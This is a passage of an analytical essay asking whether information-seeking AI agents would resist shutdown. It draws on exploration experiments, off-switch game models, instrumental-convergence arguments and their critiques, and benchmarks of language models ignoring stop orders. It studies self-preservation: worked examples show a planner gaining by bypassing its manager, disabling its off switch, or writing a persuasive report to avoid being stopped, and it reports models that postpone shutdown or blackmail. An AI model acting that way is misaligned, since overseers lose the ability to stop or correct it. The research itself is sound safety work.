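| Curious, random network | 7.32 | 29.03 | 36 | 6 |

In a typical game, staying alive added almost nothing to an agent's score. A general tendency to survive therefore can't explain most of what the curious agents achieved, although their median scores were also far below human level.

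The mean scores look very different because, in a minority of games, survival alone earns a very high score. The "do not die" agent reached human level in eight games, more than either curious agent. In games like these, researchers who left the flag in place could easily mistake its effect for that of curiosity.

The two teams used different learning algorithms and networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curiosity. It also compares scores rather than survival times, so it doesn't show whether curiosity made the agents survive longer.

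### When does caution get in the way of exploring?

An agent that treats game over as the end of all reward can also become too careful. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a player called Alice, who suspects that a difficult jump leads to a secret room. If the jump fails, the game is over. Such an agent would value that outcome at zero, but Alice would only have to replay the parts of the game she already knows.

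Suppose, for illustration, that playing safely is worth 12 units of novelty, reaching the secret room is worth 25, and the jump succeeds 40% of the time. If a game over is worth nothing, the jump is worth 0.4 × 25 = 10 units on average, so Alice should play safely. If a game over leads to a new game worth 8 units to her, the jump is worth 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 14.8 units, so she should try it.

Burda and colleagues tested the two ways of counting rewards in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with 24 rooms on its first level and many ways to die. Their reward, slightly different from the earlier one, is the error of a network that learns to copy a fixed random network's output for the current screen. The error is large when the screen is unfamiliar. Agents trained only on this reward found more rooms when they counted rewards across games than when they stopped counting at game over. They also found more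 rooms when they looked further ahead, with a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99, and one of those runs found 21.

This result fits the idea that the flag makes agents overcautious, but the researchers counted rooms rather than risks taken, so the flag could have hurt exploration in some other way.

They kept the game-over flag for the game's own points, because an agent that added up points across games could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat this forever. Whether a game over is worth avoiding therefore depends on what the agent is collecting, since it can earn the same points again after a restart but will find little that is still new.

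### A restart costs much less than a shutdown

In the earlier sections, the end of a campaign was an absorbing state, where nothing more could be learned. A game over in the large-scale study is much milder, because the agent keeps everything its networks have learned and loses only its place in the game.

Suppose an agent has reached an area that offers one unit of novelty at every step, with no end in sight. If it dies, it has to replay 200 familiar steps, worth 0.1 units each, before it gets back. The losses are:

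| Discount factor | Loss from a restart | Loss from a true end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 78 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 163 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 178 | 10,000 |

With a short horizon, the two losses are similar because the agent gives little weight to anything after the replay. As the horizon grows, the loss from a restart levels off near 180 units, while the loss from a true end keeps growing. A far-sighted agent could therefore treat a game over as a minor setback and still have a strong incentive to avoid a permanent shutdown.

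In this respect, a permanent end would create a stronger incentive than the Atari results suggest, but an agent may find it harder to learn to respond to that incentive. The Breakout agent learned what happens after a game over by going through it repeatedly. No agent can learn about its own permanent end that way, so it would need a model that predicts the end, a warning from its designers, or evidence from what happened to others.

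Nobody was trying to stop these agents. They lost lives because a ball got past the paddle or an enemy reached them, and they avoided this by playing the game well. Their behaviour is evidence about whether an agent loses something when the game ends and whether it acts to avoid that loss, but not about whether it would resist a person trying to stop it.

### Why do some curious agents seek out danger?

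Novelty can also lead an agent towards the things that kill it. Burda and colleagues noticed that their agent often kept interacting with dangerous objects once it had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. It behaved similarly in Pitfall!, another Atari game.

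They suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to get into and the agent has seen few of them. An agent that always dies near a skull gets very little practice at predicting what happens beside one. (This agent also received the game's points during training, so its behaviour isn't the product of curiosity alone.)

Dying can itself be novel. In the researchers' plot of the curiosity reward over one game, several peaks came when the agent lost a life and others when it narrowly escaped an enemy. A new way to die might therefore attract the agent the first few times. Under the boredom explanation, the agent avoids dying only if it would lose more novelty afterwards than the death provides.

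### Prediction error is not information gain

The agents in these experiments maximized surprise, not information gain. Like the idealized agents that sought unpredictable observations, they can keep earning reward from pure noise.

Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed the agent's progress towards the goal, although the agent sometimes reached it after enough training. The researchers hadn't seen this effect in their game experiments, but it appeared in a game soon afterwards.

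In the later tests on Montezuma's Revenge, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the doorway, it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it through.

That agent would lose reward if it were stopped, even though it had nothing left to learn there. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), other curiosity rewards also fail to shrink reliably with experience, because they mix up what the agent could still learn with what is random.

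The random-network reward reduces this problem because the network the agent has to copy always gives the same output for the same screen. But the reward still measures how unfamiliar a screen is, and the agent may learn nothing about how the world works from an unfamiliar screen.

### What have newer experiments changed?

Recent work has made exploration more effective and has included endings that count as final. It has also changed restarts in ways that weaken the Breakout argument. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) describes agents that earn reward for screens unlike those in their memory, which the researchers clear at the start of every episode. Within one generation of training, the opening screens therefore count as new each time, so an agent that added up this reward across episodes would have much less reason to avoid starting again.

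In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) compared adults, children and several kinds of agent playing Crafter, a game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and has to keep up its health, food and water. Each episode has a new map. They measured how much of the map each player visited and how many of the game's achievements it reached, and adults outscored the curious agents on every measure. They did not measure how well players avoided death. Only one agent, trained on the game's goals for comparison, was explicitly rewarded for staying alive.

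Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, trained agents to walk along a simulated sidewalk, where a wrong move can end the episode without any penalty or other feedback. An ordinary learning agent lasted 115 steps on average, out of a possible 150. To make the agent more careful, the researchers added an intrinsic penalty for views that resembled examples of danger. But the agent always received a slight penalty, even in safe places, so ending the episode became the best way to stop the penalties, and the average episode fell to 61 steps.

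A more selective penalty, applied only to movement sequences that resembled an approach to danger, worked better. In two of its three settings, the agents lasted 129 and 135 steps. These agents followed a kind of artificial fear rather than curiosity, so the experiment mainly shows how much the sign of a reward matters in practice.

The closest thing to a curious agent that can die permanently is an agent that values having many possible futures. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that an agent should maximize the variety of its future actions and situations, measured as entropy. A dead agent can only stay where it is, so its future entropy is zero. In their simulation, the agent uses up energy as it moves through four rooms and can refill at food sources. It roams widely when it has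 plenty of energy and heads almost straight for food when it has little.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends this to an agent that doesn't know where the food is. The agent lives on a five-by-five grid with two food sources in opposite corners, and it has to visit a source to find out whether there is food. If its energy reaches zero, the run ends, and every such state has a value of zero. While it is alive, its five possible actions give it up to ln 5 = 1.61 nats of entropy per step. The agent travelled between the two sources, exploring or looking for food depending on its energy and beliefs.

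These agents explore and protect themselves with no reward for survival, much as we would expect from the argument about continuation value. But they calculate their behaviour from a correct model that includes starvation, so they don't have to discover that death is final. They also value variety rather than knowledge. An agent can keep varying its actions forever, so its incentive to survive remains even after it has learned everything about its world.

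For comparison, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also simulated agents that do value information. These agents mostly stayed around a single food source. But their objective also included a preference against running out of energy, so the simulation can't show whether valuing information alone would have kept them alive.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. It tests each of 24 intrinsic rewards in the same agent, which learns a model of its world and predicts whether the episode will continue. Curiosity was the strongest family of rewards overall. In Craftax, a faster version of Crafter, the best curious agent reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task itself, before any practice aimed at the task. The main comparisons measure how useful the learned model is for later tasks, not how long the agents survive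 while exploring.

The same set-up could answer the question if researchers also counted deaths. They could compare agents that restart on a familiar map, agents that restart on a new one, and agents for which death ends all reward. A control agent with a small constant reward would show how much of the avoidance comes from the end-of-episode signal and how much from curiosity.

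## Would an information-seeking system leave its off switch alone?

In the experiments so far, nobody tried to stop the agent. A model of resistance needs a person who can switch the agent off and an agent that can prevent it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a very simple model with both.

A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a person. The robot's only goal is to maximize the person's utility, but it isn't sure whether U is positive or negative. It has three options:

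- It can act without asking, for example by disabling its off switch first. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

A person with good judgement allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting for the person's decision is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. If the robot doesn't wait, it can expect at most max(E[U], 0), which is never more than the value of waiting, because the person allows the good outcomes and prevents the bad ones.

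Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A robot assistant can book an expensive hotel for a traveller, and it considers every value of U within some range equally likely. The last row adds a robot that is certain:

| What the robot believes about U | Book without asking | Propose and wait |
|---|---|---|
| Between −40 and 60 | 10 | 18 |
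| Between −10 and 90 | 40 | 40.5 |
| Exactly 40 | 40 | 40 |

In the first row, the traveller has a 40% chance of disliking the hotel, with an average loss of 20 if they do, so waiting avoids an expected loss of 8. In the second row, waiting avoids an expected loss of only 0.5. A robot that is certain about U gains nothing by waiting, because the traveller can't correct it.

Such a robot also has no reason to tolerate the traveller's mistakes. If it expects the traveller to refuse by accident one time in twenty, waiting is worth 38, so the robot books without asking. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

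For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the benefit of waiting over the best alternative:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief. The function π(U) is the chance that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope, which is steeper when the person's decision depends more on U. P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decision depends on U. The second is what it would lose if its switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning.

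More uncertainty therefore makes the robot more willing to wait, but a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants is also less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off: an overconfident robot may not let an unreliable person switch it off, while a very unsure robot asks too often to be of much help. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a later version in which the person first sends the robot a signal about their preferences. It proves that a robot facing a person with limited rationality will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

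### Replacing the person's utility with information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't apply their game to information gain, but doing so takes only one substitution. Suppose a planner expects to learn two more bits if its campaign continues. There is a 30% chance that the laboratory manager will stop it, for reasons unrelated to how much it would learn. The planner's options are worth:

- bypassing the manager: 2 bits;
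- switching itself off: 0 bits;
- waiting for the manager's decision: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4 bits.

The planner does best by bypassing the manager, which gains it 0.6 bits. The formula for Δ gives the same answer. The manager's decision doesn't depend on the amount of information, so the first term is zero and the second is −2 × 0.3 = −0.6. For the same reason, the planner treats a shutdown by the manager the same way as one caused by lightning.

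The off-switch game depends on uncertainty about what is worth doing. An information-seeking planner may be very unsure about the world, which is why it runs experiments, but it already knows that it wants information, so the manager's decision can't correct its goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the related point that the original result depends on an AI that is already trying to optimize a human's utility. Similarly, *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a human veto is a disadvantage to an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees human intervention as interference rather than useful correction.

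A planner that values only information gains nothing by letting the manager correct its estimate of how much it will learn. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the instrument is broken, and the manager knows whether it is and stops the campaign only in that case. If the instrument works, the remaining tests provide two bits. Waiting for the manager's decision is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 bits. Bypassing the manager is also worth 1.4 bits, because the planner counts only information, so running useless tests is no worse for it than stopping.

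If the remaining tests also carry a total penalty of 0.5 bits, waiting is worth 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 bits and bypassing the manager is worth only 0.9, so the planner now has a reason to wait. But if the manager stops the tests because fumes are reaching the room next door, and the planner's score ignores fumes, stopping still counts only as a loss in that score.

Bypassing a person also takes effort. Suppose each remaining test yields one bit, disabling the switch takes as long as one test, and there is a 30% chance that the manager will stop the campaign before the next test. With three tests left, leaving the switch alone yields 2.1 bits on average and disabling it yields 2. With four left, leaving it alone yields 2.8 and disabling it yields 3, so the planner disables it. With twenty left, the gap grows to 14 against 19. A greedy selector, which considers only the next test, would never give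 up that test to disable the switch.

### Could the manager's decision teach the planner enough?

A planner that values information might value the manager's decision as evidence. If the decision provides I bits that the planner couldn't get any other way, waiting has a value of 1.4 + I, which is more than the value of bypassing the manager when I is greater than 0.6.

The planner could leave its off switch alone to learn what the manager decides, but only if little else remains to be learned. Even if the planner is as curious about the manager as about its experiments, a yes-or-no decision with a 30% chance of "no" can provide at most 0.88 bits. Waiting for that decision loses, on average, 30% of the information the campaign has left to gather, which is more than 0.88 bits whenever more than about 2.9 bits remain.

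Information about the question the planner is already studying helps even less. If one of four equally likely faults is present and the remaining tests would identify it, the planner can get both bits of information without the manager. Waiting can at best match this, and only if an order to stop would by itself reveal the fault.

The planner may also be able to hear the decision without obeying it. Neth shows that these come apart in the hotel example. The robot believes that U is between −10 and 90, but now the traveller's answer is misleading with probability ε. Waiting and obeying is worth:

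0.9 · (1 − ε) · 45 − 0.1 · ε · 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking without asking is worth 40, so the robot stops deferring once ε exceeds about 1.2%. When ε is 2%, obeying the traveller's answer is worth 39.7, while listening to it and then choosing freely is worth 40, because the robot books the hotel whatever it hears. A robot can therefore value the traveller's answer as evidence and still ignore it.

The reply fails for the information-seeking planner because of the same option. Valuing information gives a system a reason to ask people questions, but not to do what they say. If the planner asks the manager, hears the answer and continues anyway, it gets 2 + I bits, which is always more than 1.4 + I. This assumes that asking has no downside and that the manager answers honestly even though the answer has no effect.

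Neth also argues that an AI might not value learning about people's preferences at all. Good's theorem about free evidence assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases, or doubts its own updating, can rationally refuse free evidence. This is a serious problem for the original game, but less so here, because the planner is built to maximize learning.

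A designer could instead build the original robot, which is uncertain about what people want, and let it learn. But its reason to wait would fade as it learned, because the benefit of waiting falls to zero as its uncertainty does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that if the robot can learn what people want in other ways, it may disable its switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide whether to act. A system that is good at gathering information could do this more easily.

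If the system reaches the right answer about people's preferences, the loss of deference may be harmless. But if it starts from bad assumptions, it could become confident in a wrong answer. Neth suspects that choosing good starting assumptions about human preferences is as hard as writing down the right goal, the difficulty the off-switch game was supposed to avoid.

### Sharing the person's goals doesn't guarantee deference

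The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, AAAI 2025) drops this assumption. In this version, an AI assistant and a fully rational person share exactly the same goal, but each can see things that the other can't.

In one example, a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant writes code of an older or newer type, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

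| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can't tell which type of code they are approving. On version 1.0, they risk a crash worth −5, so they do best to refuse. On version 2.0, they approve. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The best plan is for the assistant to run older code without asking and ask first only when the code is newer. Older code does little harm on the wrong version, and the person knows that any request concerns newer code. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. An assistant with no selfish goals therefore does better by sometimes giving the person no chance to stop it.

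Giving the person more information can make the assistant wait even less, because it makes a better division of labour possible. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. The assistant should always wait if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, but it should run one type of code without asking if the person sees the whole number.

In these examples, the assistant bypasses the person for the person's own benefit, at least as measured by the payoffs. Garber and colleagues caution that such payoffs may not capture everything people care about. They also show that if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, no policy does better than always waiting. A more limited communication channel can lead it to wait less.

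A laboratory planner often has readings that its manager hasn't seen, so giving it the manager's goals wouldn't guarantee that it waits for permission. But the game lasts a single round and has no penalty for asking, so it leaves out future information, the main reason an information-seeking planner has to continue. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the game to many rounds and treats shutdown as an absorbing state with a fixed utility per step (zero, for a planner that counts only its own information).

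### Would almost any goal have the same effect?

Other goals besides gathering information also require a system to keep working. Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee, which it can't do if it's switched off. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation would be useful for most goals, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made this part of a broader thesis called instrumental convergence. The thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue a few intermediate goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, because these help with so many final goals.

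*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this argument into theorems. It studies agents that behave optimally in a world with a finite number of states, each with a reward. An agent's power in a state is roughly the value it could achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. A state that leaves more options open usually gives the agent more power.

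To define what "most" goals favour, they take a reward function and consider every way of assigning its rewards to different states. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three places forever: shut down, in room A or in room B. The rewards 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these places in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown in the other four. If there were 99 rooms and one highest reward, shutdown would get that reward in only one case out of 100.

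Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with Pac-Man. A player about to meet a ghost can move towards it, which leads to the "game over" screen, or away from it, towards thousands of other outcomes. Moving away is better for most reward functions, even though most reward functions have nothing to do with Pac-Man's usual score. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could.

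The theorems cover perfectly optimal agents that can see the whole state of a finite world, although Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to apply more widely. The result about avoiding shutdown is for agents that maximize average reward over an endless future, and it has little bearing on an information-seeker with a fixed list of hypotheses. Such a planner can learn only a limited amount, so its average gain over an endless future is zero whether it is shut down today or never. Comparing 1.4 bits with 2 is a more direct argument because it uses the total information at stake and doesn't require counting other goals.

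### What the critics dispute

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power can help with many goals but denies that this shows agents will pursue power, let alone pursue it until they permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, for example, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

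Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the argument about shutdown has the same gap. Survival may help an agent achieve one of its goals while conflicting with another, such as respecting what people want. To predict that the agent will avoid shutdown, we need to know all its goals and how much weight it gives each. If continuing to run would cause a catastrophe, many ordinary goals would count in favour of stopping.

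A request to shut down may also change what the agent believes. Suppose the agent thinks it can do more good by continuing, but a person urgently asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so an agent that wants to avoid disasters may prefer to stop. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

Other objections concern the theorems themselves. An agent acts on the rewards it has, so we can infer little about what it will do from the fact that most rearrangements of those rewards would favour survival. Thorstad gives the example of someone who would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values this person places on the two acts would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have become one.

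Thorstad also proposes a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. An agent that enters the network can never leave and does nothing but count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this is an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that counting sheep is no better than being shut down. In the second case, the number of available states doesn't reliably predict what an agent will value.

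An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), adds that the theorems make few assumptions about designers, who don't choose goals at random. It also objects to models of agents that are wise enough to overpower humanity but not to understand why they shouldn't.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some important truth in the idea of instrumental convergence and gives it a more general mathematical form. But it concludes that in many situations, no option clearly gives an agent more power than the others, so the idea doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

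### Which objections apply when the goal is information?

The objections to counting goals have little force against a planner whose goal is already known. Its designer has chosen long-run information, so it doesn't matter how many other goals would favour survival. Nor would Dreamland attract it: there is nothing to learn from counting sheep, so entering Dreamland is as bad as being shut down. (A sealed world full of unsolved puzzles might be another matter.)

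These objections become somewhat stronger again if the planner learns its goal through training, because a system rewarded for information may learn to value something else. We would then need evidence about what it had learned.

Thorstad's point about multiple goals doesn't help if information is the planner's only goal, but it matters for almost any system someone would build. In the earlier example, the planner gains 0.6 bits by bypassing the manager. If it values obeying the manager more than that, it waits. With 100 bits left to learn and the same 30% chance of a stop, it would have to value obedience at more than 30 bits. Experiments are needed to find out whether current AI agents give instructions enough weight.

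An information-seeking system may not stop when asked, even if it treats the request as evidence. For example, an urgent request might lead it to predict that the next test could destroy the laboratory. It would then have a reason to stop only if the accident would also destroy something it values, such as unreported results. Harm to the people in the building would not give it a reason to stop unless its score included that harm.

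This also weakens the objection about wise fools. The planner could predict exactly who would get hurt and understand that people consider this wrong, but neither would affect its score, which counts only information. Thorstad separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and argues that anyone who expects advanced systems to lack either must give reasons. This planner's lack of moral motivation is an assumption about its design, and it would be a mistake to extend that assumption to every AI system that does science.

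The objection about the degree of harm applies in full. A gain of 0.6 bits gives the planner a reason to avoid being stopped, but it doesn't follow that the planner would hurt anyone to do so, let alone seize power. Whether it would depends on its other options. Suppose it could write the manager a convincing report. That would cut the chance of a stop from 30% to 10%, so the two-bit campaign would yield an expected 1.8 bits. Disabling the switch would yield the full 2 bits if nobody noticed. But if there were a 15% chance that the manager would notice and shut everything down at once, disabling it would yield only 1.7 expected bits, and the planner would write the report instead.

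## Do current AI agents resist being stopped, and is information the reason?

Unlike the planner in the earlier examples, the agents that researchers now test for resistance to shutdown don't have one known goal. They are language models with a task to do, such as fixing a bug, and nobody built them to maximize information gain. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that they don't even explore out of curiosity. A curious agent would predict how its environment will respond and choose actions that should improve those predictions, whereas current agents mostly explore at random. Tests on them are therefore only indirect evidence about an information-seeking planner, but they do include an order to stop, which the robots and game players never faced.

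### How often do agents disobey a stop order?

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) turned recordings of software work into shutdown tests. They cut off each of 150 recordings at ten points, inserted each of six versions of a stop request, and saved the responses of seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which showed whether the request came from the operator.

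A response counted as non-compliant if the model postponed stopping, refused to stop or carried on working. This happened in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software projects), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded sessions with human developers). The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below about 0.3% on all three.

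Some non-compliance is barely resistance. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses with a usable label on SWE-chat, the agent said it accepted the order but chose the "postpone" command.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks with no signature and no way to check one. Non-compliance rose sharply for several models, but the two sets of figures aren't quite comparable. With the check available, an empty or garbled response went into a separate category. Without it, anything other than a stop counted as non-compliant. The middle column below applies the stricter count to the runs with the check, on Terminal-Bench:

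| Model | Non-compliant, with check (%) | Did not stop, with check (%) | Did not stop, without check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 26.1 | 47.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 29.1 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 23.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 28.5 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 |

Removing the check still makes a large difference for most models, though the difference for Qwen is smaller than in the headline figures. Removing it has the opposite effect on DeepSeek, perhaps because the model handled the extra protocol poorly.

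An agent can also have the opposite problem and obey any text that tells it to stop. In tests with stop requests hidden inside data files, which the agents should have ignored, Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none.

### Do clearer instructions remove the resistance?

ShutdownMod tests what an agent does after a shutdown order, but it gives the agent no chance to interfere with the shutdown itself. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave agents that chance in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*.

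As Thorstad describes the experiment, thirteen models had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the resistance rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above all other instructions. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. It also reports that the experiment included over 100,000 trials and that the highest resistance rate was 97%, despite an explicit instruction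 to allow shutdown.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version:

| What the model was told | Complied at once (%) |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; no advance warning of a shutdown | 7 |
| A shutdown may come, and it must comply | 84 |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100 |
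| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100 |
| No advance warning, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100 |

The 7% figure overstates the problem, because the measure counts even an attempt to save work as a failure to comply. The model had been told both to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down, and the DeepMind team concludes that it was unsure which instruction took priority.

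A commenter on the post disagrees, arguing that the model does see that avoiding shutdown would help it, but that clear instructions outweigh that reason. The table fits both readings. It does show that these models differ from a planner that values only information, since no instruction would change what such a planner loses by stopping. The models give instructions some weight, and here that was enough. But only a few maths problems were at stake. Instructions need more weight when a model has more to gain by continuing, so we can't infer from perfect compliance in a short quiz what would happen in a long campaign.

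Thorstad adds that the maths experiment involved no serious harm and only one kind of task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4.

The models may also have recognized that they were being tested. When Gemini was given no warning, it failed to comply in some runs, and in a third of those its reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. With the warning, it failed to comply in fewer runs, but 89% of them included this reasoning. SWE-chat is better in this respect because outside judges rated its transcripts about as likely to be tests as they rated transcripts from real use.

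### Which explanation fits best?

Biyani and colleagues had another model sort the non-compliant responses by the reason they gave:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench (%) | Terminal-Bench (%) | SWE-chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| None given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

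The remaining responses fall into smaller categories, none of which is about losing the chance to learn something. This absence is weak evidence, because the researchers never asked the sorting model to look for that reason, and it would probably have put any response that mentioned it under "the task comes first" or "other".

A wish to complete the task has the most support. It is also the explanation that the team behind the maths experiment favours, according to ScienceAlert. Kimi, for example, confirmed that one shutdown request was genuine and postponed it anyway, because it had finished the fix but not submitted it. The six versions of the request provide better evidence than such statements. One told the agent that the team had cancelled the task and would not use its changes. In all three settings this version produced the least non-compliance, for example 1.1% on Terminal-Bench,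 compared with 6.4% for a scheduled shutdown. Cancelling a task removes the point of finishing it but leaves just as much to learn, so an information-seeker would have had no reason to give in more easily. (The requests differ in other ways as well, and without the signature check an order from a human overseer produced even less non-compliance than a cancellation.)

Doubt about the sender explains another large part of the disobedience. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen disobeyed 28.7% of the requests it hadn't confirmed as genuine and 1.8% of those it had confirmed. Models chose whether to check, so checking may not have caused the whole difference. On SWE-chat the rates were closer, at 12.3% for unconfirmed requests and 5.4% for confirmed ones, so some of the disobedience there had little to do with doubt.

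Models might also be imitating what people write about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI systems. They then had the models choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The model trained on ordinary text picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered this to 31%, and adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate only to 51%, and had no effect on questions about situations the documents didn't cover.

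A similar approach works on a much larger model. In a fictional scenario from Anthropic, an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training the model on documents about Claude's intended values and on stories about AIs that behave well. They think the original model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and defaulted to acting as AIs usually do in such stories.

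Imitation also makes a model's stated reasons for resisting shutdown less trustworthy. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to argue against their own shutdown by citing lost context and unfinished work. A model could similarly learn to object to losing knowledge, even if the amount it would lose doesn't affect its choices.

Some of the agents that kept working after a stop order, especially those that gave no reason, may just have handled the interruption badly. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) finds that strong models still have trouble when a user interrupts a long web task to change the request.

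### Does resistance come early or late?

One way to test whether an agent resists being stopped because it values information is to look at when it resists. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent would learn 0.3 bits from each. It would miss 3 bits if stopped at the start, but only 0.3 if stopped before the last step. An agent that values information should therefore resist most at the start.

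Now suppose the agent cares only about finishing, and each step has a 10% chance of ruining the task. At the start, the agent has a 35% chance of success, so it loses little by being stopped. Before the last step, its chance is 90%, so it has more to lose and should resist most near the end.

Biyani and colleagues' data allow a rough version of this comparison. The table gives non-compliance by how far into the recording the order arrived:

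| Position of the order | SWE-bench (%) | SWE-bench, no check (%) | Terminal-Bench (%) | Terminal-Bench, no check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 0.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| Just past halfway | 0.8 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 16.9 |
| Last tenth | 1.2 | 10.0 | 1.9 | 22.9 |

On SWE-bench, resistance follows the pattern for finishing, with or without the signature check. On SWE-chat, the resistance rate stays between 1.2% and 1.5%. Terminal-Bench with the check is harder to interpret, because resistance peaks in the middle and is lowest at the end.

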